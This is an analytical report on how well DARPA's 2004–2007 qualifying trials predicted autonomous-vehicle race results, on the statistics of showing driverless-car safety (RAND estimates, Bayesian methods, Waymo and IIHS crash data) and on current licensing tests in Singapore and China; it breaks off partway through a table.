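Adding new terrain would have helped most, since it would have exposed Golem 2's fault and given the other faults more chances to appear. But the tests also have to include the conditions that trigger a fault. Desert driving on a calm day would not have revealed Meteor's trouble with dust, and in hundreds of miles of practice, Alice apparently never met the combination of conditions that made it fail.

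Keeping the course secret would probably have mattered less for these seven vehicles. It would have made the scores a better measure of ability by stopping teams from adjusting their vehicles to a particular wall or gate, as NaviGATOR's team did at the speedway. But Golem 2 would have run out of memory on a 22-mile route, and CajunBot's motor would have burned out, whether or not the route was familiar.

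The direct tests have a different weakness, since someone has to think of them first. They look obvious now because the race showed what to look for. In September 2005, holding CajunBot's brake on for an hour would have been one of hundreds of possible checks, and the team had limited time. A long drive in realistic conditions can reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for, which justifies some of its cost.

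Sending 43 vehicles across 25 miles of open desert would have been expensive for DARPA, which would have needed land, permits and a crew behind each vehicle. Most of the vehicles would probably have broken down. The trial would have helped the teams more than the judges, because the teams would have had time to make repairs.

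## Qualification in the 2004 and 2007 races

The 2005 qualifying course lacked many of the conditions that later stopped vehicles in the desert. The 2004 qualifying course was shorter and easier than the one in 2005, and in the 2007 qualifying event the vehicles had to drive among moving traffic.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at the qualifying event | 20 to 23 | 43 | 35 |
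| Qualifying course | 1.36 miles, flat | About 2.5 miles, with a hill and a tunnel | Three areas, two of them with moving traffic |
| Vehicles admitted to the race | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Length of the race (miles) | 142 | 132 | About 60 |
| Vehicles that completed it | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| When teams learned the route | 2 to 3 hours before | 2 hours before | Map 1 to 2 days before, order of checkpoints 5 minutes before |

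### The 2004 trial at the speedway

In its April 2003 rules, DARPA planned to inspect and test every vehicle on the day before the race. By March 2004, DARPA had expanded this to four days of trials at the California Speedway, which also hosted the 2005 trials.

DARPA invited 25 teams, but accounts differ on how many came. *15 Teams Qualify for Mojave Robot Race* (Spagat, 2004) describes a course with gravel pits, metal rods and other barriers. The course also had a moving obstacle and an underpass that blocked the satellite signal. Each vehicle had two chances. Carnegie Mellon's *Sandstorm Qualifies for $1 Million DARPA Grand Challenge* reported that Sandstorm, a converted Humvee from the university's Red Team, was the only vehicle to finish in the first round. Seven vehicles had finished by the end of the second round.

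DARPA admitted those seven and eight others. A spokeswoman told Spagat that the key criterion was whether a vehicle posed a risk to people or the environment. A vehicle that couldn't drive far could still meet that criterion, since one that stops at the first obstacle is fairly harmless. DARPA also had a judge with a kill switch follow each vehicle, so admitting a weak one added little risk.

The table lists the 15 vehicles in their starting order. DARPA based that order on the test runs, according to *Final robot grunts picked for $1million DARPA race* (The Register, 2004). The distances come from *Racing Toward Robotics* (Lawlor, 2004), and most of the causes come from *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004).

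| Start | Team | Finished the qualifying course | Miles in the race | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red Team (Sandstorm) | Yes | 7.4 | Slid off a hairpin bend |
| 2 | SciAutonics II | Yes | 6.7 | Stuck in an embankment |
| 3 | Caltech | Yes | 1.3 | Went through a fence and could not get back |
| 4 | Digital Auto Drive | Yes | 6.0 | Stuck on a rock after a pause |
| 5 | Virginia Tech | Yes | 0 | Brakes locked |
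| 6 | Axion Racing | Yes | 0 | Circled the wrong way |
| 7 | CajunBot | No | 0 | Brushed a wall |
| 8 | ENSCO | No | 0 | Flipped over |
| 9 | CIMAR | No | 0.45 | Tangled in wire |
| 10 | Palos Verdes High School | No | 0 | Hit a concrete obstacle |
| 11 | SciAutonics I | No | 0.75 | Left the route and could not find it again |
| 12 | TerraMax | Yes | 1.2 | Could not get past some bushes |
| 13 | TerraHawk | No | – | Withdrew |
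| 14 | Golem Group | No | 5.2 | Throttle trouble on a hill |
| 15 | Blue Team | No | – | Withdrew |

For the 13 vehicles that started, the rank correlation between starting order and distance driven is 0.36, the same as for DARPA's starting order in 2005. TerraMax started 12th although it had finished the qualifying course, perhaps because of its size, as in 2005. Moving it to seventh, behind the other six finishers, raises the correlation to 0.46.

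As in 2005, the trial picked out a few strong entrants but ranked the rest poorly. The top four qualifiers took four of the five longest distances. Among the other nine, starting order did not predict distance. Five of them never left the start area, including two that had finished the qualifying course. The Golem Group's truck went the farthest of the nine, though it had not finished the qualifying course and was the last of the 13 to start. With so few vehicles, and several separated by less than a mile, the poor ranking below the top four could easily be due to chance.

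### Why Sandstorm stopped at mile 7

Sandstorm led both the trial and the race, so its trial ranking was accurate, but it covered only 5 percent of the race route. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004) explains what went wrong at each point.

Sandstorm's software changed slightly between qualifying and the race. To handle the moving obstacle at the speedway, the team had written a separate program that divided the ground ahead into cells and counted the laser hits in each. If a cell close ahead on the planned path had too many hits, the program set the vehicle's speed to zero until the object had gone. It also misclassified gentle slopes as obstacles, which did little harm on a flat course but would have caused false stops in the desert. The team therefore removed it for the race, which left Sandstorm's navigation software with no way to make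 a temporary stop.

In the race, Sandstorm relied heavily on preparation that a 1.36-mile course could hardly have tested. Team members had driven many of the possible desert routes and recorded their positions. On race morning, software planned a path through DARPA's waypoints and 14 people corrected it by hand. The vehicle followed this path, using its lasers to make small adjustments.

Nine minutes after the start, Sandstorm hit posts at two gates on the same road crossing. Its lasers had detected the posts, but the path software put the swerve in the wrong place and steered too gently. The team already knew about this weakness. Sandstorm later took almost two minutes to push over a third post.

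The vehicle then hit a boulder, mainly because of the planned path. The team's software let the vehicle move only a limited distance from that path, and at this point the permitted strip was a metre wide and lay about a metre left of the road's centre. The vehicle had detected the road correctly but could not steer back to it.

At the hairpin, a sharp angle in the planned path triggered a filter that discarded the laser readings, so Sandstorm steered by its estimated position alone. The angular path, errors in the estimated position and a steering program that tended to cut corners moved it 1.5 to 2 metres to the left. Its left wheels dropped off the trail and it came to rest against a large rock, where it spun its wheels for 400 seconds until the crew following it disabled it.

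Urmson and colleagues noted that all the incidents happened close to power lines and that position errors contributed to them, though they doubted that these were the root cause. Caltech's Alice had similar trouble near power lines in the 2005 race.

### What DARPA changed for 2005

DARPA published draft rules for the next race in August 2004 and invited public comments for a month (DARPA, 2004). The Register presented this as an improvement on the first race, when DARPA angered competitors by changing the rules late in 2003. DARPA's report to Congress describes the new procedures but does not identify which problems in 2004 prompted them.

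The changes nevertheless fit those problems well. In 2004, DARPA had invited teams mainly based on their technical papers. For 2005, its staff watched each vehicle drive before inviting its team. The NQE was also twice as long as the 2004 trial, teams got at least three runs instead of two, and every vehicle that went on to the desert race had finished the qualifying course.

The narrow gate and the hill on the new course corresponded to two problems in the 2004 race, in which Sandstorm and Caltech's vehicle had hit fences and the Golem Group's truck had stopped on a climb. DARPA described the NQE course's features as "representative" of the desert route. It also closed the area around the route, which prevented the kind of last-minute scouting that had helped the Red Team.

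It is hard to tell how much the new procedure contributed to the far better results in 2005, because the vehicles improved at the same time. Teams had 19 months to fix the faults the first race exposed, and Sandstorm came back and finished second. The best vehicle in a field chosen by the 2004 method would probably also have gone farther than 7 miles, though more of the field might have failed at the start.

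### The three test areas in Victorville

DARPA's third race, the Urban Challenge, took place on streets instead of in the desert. It was held on 3 November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying California traffic rules among human-driven cars and other driverless vehicles.

The qualifying event took place on the same base in the preceding week. DARPA laid over four miles of concrete barriers to create three test areas:

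- **Area A** tested merging. Human drivers circulated in both directions on a tight loop, and the vehicle had to turn left into a gap, follow the loop and turn left out of it, as many times as it could in the time allowed.
- **Area B** tested navigation and parking on a 2.8-mile course. The vehicle had to stay in its lane, get past parked cars and other obstacles, and pull into and out of a space between two cars.
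- **Area C** tested four-way stops and blocked roads. At each junction the vehicle had to work out whose turn it was, with human drivers creating harder situations on each lap. Later it met roadblocks and had to turn round and find another route.

These tests resembled the race much more closely than the speedway tests had resembled the desert race. They used streets on the same base, Area B formed part of the race course, and the vehicles had to perform the manoeuvres the race required. The race was still longer and busier, with 30 human-driven cars and a chase vehicle behind each entrant.

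DARPA also told teams in advance what it would judge. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) listed headings from the agency's technical evaluation criteria six months before the race. Basic navigation had 12 items, including staying in lane, speed limits, stop lines, excess delay, collisions, separation from other vehicles and U-turns. Basic traffic added precedence at junctions, following distance and queueing. Other criteria covered advanced navigation and advanced traffic.

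Teams could use the list to plan their work. In April, Team MIT's *Technical Report* (2007) stated that its vehicles could perform all the basic navigation behaviours and some of the basic traffic ones, and that the team was working on the advanced scenarios. The criteria also covered things the 2005 measures had left out, so a vehicle could now lose credit for passing too close to another even if it touched nothing.

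During the eight days of testing, the driverless vehicles struck only one traffic car. The professionals driving the traffic cars deserve part of the credit, since they could brake or steer away when a driverless vehicle pulled out in front of them. They also sounded their horns to alert officials to aggressive driving. A count of near misses would have been useful alongside the collision count, because it would have shown how often safety depended on the human drivers.

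### Eleven finalists instead of twenty

DARPA named 36 semifinalists in August 2007 and planned to send the top 20 to the race, according to the University of Virginia (2007). One of the 36 was Team Jefferson, which had narrowly missed the 2005 race with a car called Tommy and now entered Tommy Jr. Of the 35 teams that took part in the qualifying event, DARPA admitted 11 to the race. Team Jefferson was not among them.

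The reason was mainly safety, since people would be sitting in the traffic cars and officials would be standing near the course, whereas the desert route had been almost empty. In 2005, DARPA had a limited number of places and nearly filled them. In 2007, it left nine planned places empty because it did not think enough vehicles were safe, so qualifying worked more like a pass-or-fail test than a ranking.

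Six of the 11 vehicles completed the race. Stanford's Junior crossed the line first, but Carnegie Mellon's Boss arrived a minute later with a shorter running time and won the $2 million prize. Virginia Tech's Odin came third, and the vehicles from MIT, Cornell and the Ben Franklin Racing Team also finished. The other five included TerraMax, which was heading for a building when officials stopped it just in time, and the University of Central Florida's Knight Rider, which drove into a carport.

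The completion rate rose from 22 percent in 2005 to 55 percent in 2007, which suggests that the trial predicted race performance better, but stricter selection accounts for some of the increase. If DARPA had admitted 20 vehicles instead of 11 and none of the extra nine had finished, the rate would have been 30 percent, though nobody knows how those nine would have done.

The teams also had different information in advance. DARPA gave the finalists a map of the road network when it announced them on 1 November, two days before the race, though MIT and Cornell engineers later wrote that they received it 24 hours before. Each team got the order of its checkpoints only five minutes before its start. Teams could therefore study the roads, but they could not plan a complete drive by hand, as the Red Team had in 2004, or learn from a map where the other vehicles would be.

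### The collision between Talos and Skynet

About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's Talos and Cornell's Skynet collided at low speed as they entered the main circuit, causing only minor scrapes. DARPA staff separated the vehicles, and both finished the race.

The two teams investigated the accident together, using both vehicles' data logs. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) identifies three contributing factors. The software had trouble linking sensor readings to objects, so it failed to recognise slow-moving vehicles and registered obstacles that did not exist. It also did not anticipate what the other vehicle would do. Finally, the motion planning gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to keeping away from a nearby vehicle.

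The trouble with slow vehicles arose from how Talos's obstacle detector classified objects. MIT first tried to label every car-sized object as a car, which produced many false detections in cluttered streets. The team then switched to two categories, stationary and moving. But a stationary object can seem to move as a passing vehicle's lasers hit different parts of it. To reduce these errors, the team set a high threshold of 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph, for reporting an object as moving. A car travelling below that speed could therefore appear on Talos's map as stationary.

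This had contributed to an accident earlier in the race. Caroline, a German team's car, was driving slowly towards Talos in an open area. Talos's software treated Caroline as stationary and kept planning a path between it and a fence, while Caroline kept moving into the gap. Talos made an emergency stop too late to avoid contact.

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions and close calls between driverless vehicles in six hours of racing, five of them involving Talos. At two junctions, an approaching vehicle stopped, and Talos's software calculated that the vehicle would never reach the junction. Talos moved off, but so did the other vehicle. In one case, Talos had to brake and swerve to avoid Odin.

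In one case, pausing a vehicle as a safety measure nearly caused a crash. Knight Rider had become separated from its chase vehicle, so officials paused it in the right-hand lane to let the Ben Franklin team's car pass on the left. That car had already checked the right-hand lane and started moving into it, and officials paused it too, just in time. A paused vehicle was usually safe in the desert, but pausing one in traffic could put a new obstacle in another vehicle's path.

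Fletcher and colleagues point out that the vehicles mostly drove predictably and safely, and handled many similarly complex encounters without trouble. Their list is evidence of particular weaknesses, not of a typical accident rate for such vehicles.

### Why human traffic did not expose the problem

The race was the first time so many full-size driverless vehicles had shared a course. In the qualifying event, DARPA had tested how each one behaved around people. People are forgiving because they usually make it clear whether they are going or waiting, and they get out of the way of a car that seems confused.

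An hour into the race, Skynet pulled out to pass a queue and ended up in the oncoming lane. A DARPA driver following another vehicle steered onto the kerb to get round Skynet, although there was enough room to pass on the road. The driver did not know what Skynet would do next and allowed for the worst. Neither Talos nor Skynet made that kind of allowance when they met.

A human driver's caution can hide an autonomous vehicle's fault during a test. If the vehicle pulls out too early and the human driver brakes, the merge still succeeds, though the driver may sound the horn. If the other vehicle is also autonomous and its software misreads the situation too, neither vehicle corrects the mistake. Two autonomous vehicles could therefore each pass the merging and junction tests and still collide with each other.

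Human drivers were also unlikely to produce enough of the behaviour that confused Talos. The professionals driving the traffic cars had little reason to creep forward at walking pace, or to stop halfway into a junction and start again. Driverless vehicles often did these things, because their software was cautious or had detected an obstacle that wasn't there. DARPA could have tested for this fairly cheaply by telling some of its traffic drivers to drive the same way.

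That would not have covered faults that depend on a particular combination of designs. Eleven finalists make 55 possible pairs, and the planned 20 would have made 190. DARPA could not have tested every pair in every situation within a week, but it could have sent a few pairs through the four-way stops at low speed, with a crew ready to pause both vehicles.

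## How many clean runs it takes to show that a vehicle is safe

Five of the 23 finalists in 2005 finished all four of their listed qualifying runs, and four of those five completed the desert race. Four clean runs were too few to predict that reliably, because a vehicle that fails one run in three still has about a one in five chance of finishing four in a row.

### What four clean runs rule out

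Suppose a vehicle has the same chance *p* of finishing every run, and no run affects the next. Its chance of finishing *n* runs in a row is *p*^*n*. If *p* is low, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that would have given the vehicle less than a 5 percent chance of its record. The lowest value left satisfies *p*^*n* = 0.05, so:

lowest *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

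This is the 95 percent confidence limit.

| Clean runs in a row | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Four clean runs therefore show only that a vehicle finishes at least 47 percent of the time. The number of clean runs needed to rule out a given failure rate is about 3 divided by that rate, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes about 300 clean runs.

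Stanley's true success rate was probably far above the 47 percent limit, but four runs are too few to prove it. The 23 finalists finished 58 of their 92 listed runs, or 63 percent. If all of them had been equally good, three or four would still have finished every run by luck. The race later gave good reason to think that the five that did really were better, but that evidence was separate from the qualifying runs.

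### Counting gates instead of runs

Stanley also passed all 200 gates in its four runs. Putting 200 into the formula gives a success rate of at least 98.5 percent per gate. But a vehicle with a 98.5 percent chance of passing each gate has only a 47 percent chance of passing all 50 in a run, so counting gates instead of runs adds no evidence about whether Stanley can complete a whole run cleanly.

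Even the 1.5 percent figure is valid only if the gates are independent, meaning that passing or missing one doesn't change the odds at the next. Kat-5's record shows that they were not. It passed 79 of 200 gates over four runs. If the gates had been independent, it should have passed about 20 in each run, and rarely fewer than 13 or more than 27, but it passed 2, 14, 15 and 48.

A single breakdown or badly calibrated sensor could make a vehicle miss many gates in the same run. Stanley also faced the same 50 gates four times. If its software behaved much the same way at a given gate each time, the later runs added little evidence. In the extreme case, Stanley's record counts as only 50 independent tests, and the upper limit on its miss rate rises to 5.8 percent.

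### From the course to the desert

The race was 132 miles long, or about 53 lengths of the 2.5-mile qualifying course. To have an even chance of finishing, a vehicle needed a success rate of about 98.7 percent per length, because 0.987 to the 53rd power is about 0.5. By the formula above, it takes about 230 clean runs to show that rate. At Stanley's pace of roughly ten minutes a run, one vehicle would have to drive for about 38 hours with no failures and no changes to the vehicle.

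The desert route was easier per mile than the qualifying course, but this calculation assumes that the two were equally hard. In the race, the 23 vehicles covered about 1,112 miles, or 445 lengths of the qualifying course, and 18 of them stopped. They failed on about 4 percent of those lengths, compared with 37 percent of their listed runs at the speedway. Repairs during the week explain some of the improvement, but DARPA had also put a tunnel, a hill, parked cars and 50 gates into a short course, while much of the desert route was ordinary dirt road.

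The desert was therefore easier on average, which is why Kat-5 could finish one qualifying run in four and then complete the race. But the desert also had hazards that the qualifying course lacked, and the memory faults in Golem 2 and Prospect Eleven grew worse as the vehicles drove, so the chance of failure varied from one length to the next.

### The distance needed to show that deaths are rare

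The same formula applies to injuries, with miles in place of runs. If nobody had been hurt in the 1,112 miles of the race, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that the injury rate was below about one every 370 miles. American drivers in 2013 had about one reported injury every 1.3 million miles.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to match human drivers. The US fatality rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car with that rate has a 0.9999999891 chance of getting through any one mile without a death. If *R* is this chance and *C* the confidence required, the number of death-free miles needed is:

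*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

For 95 percent confidence, the numerator is −3.0 and the denominator is −0.0000000109, so the vehicles must drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars would have to drive to measure a rate accurately, or to show that it was better than human drivers' rate.

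| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

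The larger figures are more realistic, because a car only a little safer than a human driver would usually fail the first test. A car with the same fatality rate as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22 percent chance, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

The calculation also depends on the car and its use staying the same throughout. Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini on this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Strigini still defended the conclusion, because anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving has to wait a long time before claiming an acceptable level of safety.

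### Ways to need fewer miles

Researchers can instead count crashes or injuries, which are more common than deaths, so a few million miles can be enough. But a driverless car may have a different mix of accidents from a human driver. It could have far fewer minor collisions and still occasionally make a mistake that kills someone, so a low crash rate is encouraging evidence about deaths but can't replace a count of them.

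Simulation is much cheaper than driving. By 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on roads. Engineers can also simulate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. But simulated miles can't simply be added to real ones, because a simulator contains only the hazards that its designers put in. A simulation of the desert without dust, for example, would not have revealed the problem that stopped Meteor.

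Kalra and Paddock recommended such methods, along with pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as they learn, but they thought some uncertainty would remain.

### Adding what engineers already know

Assessors may also have evidence from before a car is driven on the road, such as engineers' thorough checks of its emergency braking system. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with test results. They state how likely they think each possible failure rate is, then revise those probabilities as results come in. But few people can honestly give a probability for every possible rate, and when a test has produced no failures, a careless guess can determine the conclusion.

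Bev Littlewood, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for cases where assessors can justify only part of what they believe about a system's failure rate. The assessors state that part, such as "we are 90 percent sure that the failure rate is below this target". Of all the full sets of beliefs that fit the statement, the method uses the one that gives the least reassuring result.

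Suppose an inspector at a trial like the NQE is 90 percent sure beforehand that a vehicle fails at most once in 1,000 runs, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it fails at most once in 10. In the worst case consistent with the inspector's initial belief, the other 10 percent of the probability is that the vehicle fails just over once in 10 runs. Such a vehicle misses the inspector's target, but is more likely than any worse vehicle to produce a clean record.

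Of 1,000 such vehicles, 900 good and 100 bad, about 893 of the good ones and 43 of the bad ones will have clean records after eight runs each. The probability that a vehicle with a clean record is good is therefore 893/936, or about 95 percent.

| Confidence before any runs | After 4 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 8 |
| 50% | 60% | 29 |
| 10% | 14% | 50 |

The ordinary formula, which assumes no prior belief, requires 29 clean runs. Strong prior evidence of safety reduces that number a lot, while an inspector who starts out doubtful needs more runs.

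Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's problem. With 90 percent prior confidence that a car was 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death were enough to support 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. With 10 percent prior confidence, the car needed 476 million miles.

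The lower figure deserves some caution because those 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90 to 95 percent. The result therefore depends on the reasons for being 90 percent confident before the car has driven at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that initial confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by established methods. That makes sense if the subsystem is really independent, but Golem 2's pause command was not.

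Under this method, a death during testing greatly increases the number of test miles required. In another example, with the same 90 percent prior confidence, assessors want to show a fatality rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles. This takes about 190 million miles without a death and 3.9 billion with one. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that a good car would be almost perfect, which would make the death strong evidence that this car is not a good one.

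### Why a software change weakens earlier evidence

A clean record applies only to the version of the vehicle that completed the runs. Teams at the NQE repaired and reprogrammed their vehicles between runs, and robotaxi companies update their software while the cars are in service. An update usually improves a car, but it can also introduce a fault.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this matters. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim in their main example, and version B replaces it. If assessors were certain that B was at least as safe as A, they could count all of A's miles and B would need none of its own. If they were 99 percent sure, B would need about 19 million death-free miles, and if they were 80 percent sure, about 170 million.

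B could need more miles than A did, even though the assessors think it is probably at least as safe, because they started with strong direct evidence about A's design. For B, they have only a comparison with A, and their 20 percent doubt about that comparison is larger than their original doubt about A. If they had equally good evidence about B's own design, they could rely on that instead. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city, except that the doubt is then about the roads.

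### Waymo's record on public roads

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Google's project later became Waymo. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They drove about 51 million of those miles from April through June, a distance that would have taken RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 cars more than two years.

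Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The comparison includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by the company's researchers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo keeps applying it to new data.

The table gives the results to June 2026. Waymo shows its confidence intervals on charts but doesn't give the numbers, so the crash counts and intervals here are approximations based on its published crash reductions. They assume that the human crash rate is known exactly.

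| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

These differences are far too large to be luck. The evidence from single cities is sometimes much weaker. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

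The reductions also vary with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent. This variation is a good reason not to apply the injury figure to deaths.

Waymo combines all its software versions in these totals because smaller groups would give less certain results. This makes it harder to judge the current version. But between the totals published for March and those for June, Waymo's vehicles added 51 million miles and about 27 injury crashes, against about 160 expected from human drivers. The recent software therefore seems at least as good as the older versions, and a few months of driving are enough to check this.

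### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The main difficulty is that robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. Waymo allows for this by raising the human injury rate, estimating that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues took a different approach. They point out that such adjustments assume the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that robotaxi companies do.

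Researchers read the description of each robotaxi incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymos in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent. With 64 crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 60 to 76 percent.

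The judgements were subjective, and Teoh and colleagues say that reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow. They also had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and Waymo's competitors release little or none, so the result applies only to Waymo.

The IIHS and Waymo figures differ most in San Francisco, where IIHS found 35 percent fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the smaller reduction IIHS found. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 percent higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

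Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but this can't explain much of the reduction. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by just as much, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Streetsblog USA makes a more basic criticism, that average human driving is far too low a standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers, and old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo accepts that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be useful, but says that nobody knows how many miles such people drive. It has compared its robotaxis with newer cars, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. The robotaxis had 90 percent fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92 percent fewer than cars of all ages, so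 the age of the human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

Another reservation is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The five areas also get hardly any snow, so the record is weak evidence about winter driving.

### Whether the miles are enough to judge deaths

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's total was less than 4 million miles short of RAND's 275 million, and at its recent pace the fleet would have passed that figure about a week later. Reaching it doesn't by itself show that the vehicles are safe. RAND's figure applies to miles driven without a death by a car that doesn't change, but Waymo's total combines miles from many versions. The US fatality rate is also a poor match for city streets, because it includes highways and country roads. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries, and says it has not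 yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

Waymo may not need the billions of miles that RAND estimated, because that estimate is for a car only 20 percent safer than human drivers. If Waymo's cars cause 80 percent fewer deaths, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 85 percent chance of showing that they are safer than the US average in 2013. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

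The evidence that a driverless car is safe will come from cars already carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless vehicles were on the road. That has proved correct for deaths. Waymo had to decide whether its cars were safe enough long before they had driven enough miles to show that they were.

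## What track tests decide in the licensing of driverless vehicles today

Several licensing authorities still begin by testing vehicles on a closed course. A vehicle that passes is usually allowed on public roads with a person on board who can take over. To allow it to drive without that person, authorities need other evidence, most of it from public roads and the manufacturer's own records.

### Singapore's closed circuit

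Of today's licensing tests, Singapore's are probably the most similar to the NQE. Every autonomous vehicle must pass an assessment at the test centre CETRAN before it may use the country's roads, according to the Land Transport Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The government and Nanyang Technological University founded the centre in 2016. Its two-hectare circuit imitates local roads, and the authority and CETRAN wrote the tests with advice from the traffic police.

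The Milestone 1 (M1) test covers basic manoeuvres. *LTA reveals how AVs are tested before hitting Singaporean roads*, an article from the fleet managers' association AfMA, lists stopping for still and moving obstacles, manual takeovers and emergency stops. Passing M1 allows supervised driving, in which takeovers and emergency stops matter most. TechNode Global reported that the transport company ComfortDelGro got permission for road trials of its shuttles in December 2025, after they passed M1. The company planned to map the route and test on live roads before taking passengers, according to The Edge Singapore.

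A vehicle still in development must pass a second assessment, M2, before it can drive in heavy traffic or at complicated junctions. M2 includes advanced manoeuvres on the circuit, simulation, a document review and a road test. A vehicle that passes M2 must still have an operator on board.

To run vehicles without an operator on board, a company must have a realistic plan for a particular service and use a vehicle model that has already done similar work, with several vehicles, for at least a year. A developer without that history can qualify by passing M2 and keeping a good record for a period. The vehicle takes M1, and the authority then reviews the company's procedures and its remote operations. The last step is a continuous assessment on the approved route, with an operator on board to intervene if necessary.

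Singapore once planned something closer to a third test. A 2020 presentation published by SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, describes one milestone test for a small test area, a second for a denser area and a third for removing the operator. Under the present rules, the decision to remove the operator depends mainly on the road assessment. The rules also help answer a question de Boer (2024) raised in slides on the milestone system about how to treat vehicles already proven abroad.

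The authority's public description gives no pass marks, but its application form allows it to share test requirements with applicants as specially designated information, so a company may know far more about the test than the public does. According to De Boer, each test produces a report with a recommendation, which the authority treats as one of several criteria. As with the NQE, officials can consider factors that the scores leave out, and outsiders cannot easily tell how officials weighed them.

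### China's closed sites

China's national trial rules, which three ministries issued in 2021, also require vehicles to be tested on a closed site before they go on the road. An outside testing body examines how the vehicle responds to traffic signals, obstacles, pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. It also checks positioning, emergency avoidance, handover to a person and what the vehicle does when it cannot continue. The rules list these subjects but leave the pass marks to technical standards and local authorities.

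Passing the track test lets the company apply to test on designated roads with a safety operator. Before the vehicle can carry passengers or goods on a trial basis, it must drive itself for 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres in the intended area without a traffic offence or an at-fault crash.

Driving 1,000 kilometres without a crash is a sensible check that the vehicle copes with the local streets, but it is very little evidence about the crash rate. By the rule of three from the previous section, it rules out only a rate above about one crash every 330 kilometres. At this stage, the safety operator and the limited area provide most of the protection for people.

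### Five kinds of evidence

Since 2018 a working group at the United Nations has developed a method that treats track tests as one of several sources of evidence. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a report from the French transport ministry, lists an audit, simulation, track tests and tests in real conditions. The rules based on this work add monitoring after the vehicle goes into service.

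| Evidence | What it adds | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the maker's safety management | Whether the maker records faults, finds their causes and fixes them before release | Faults the maker doesn't know about |
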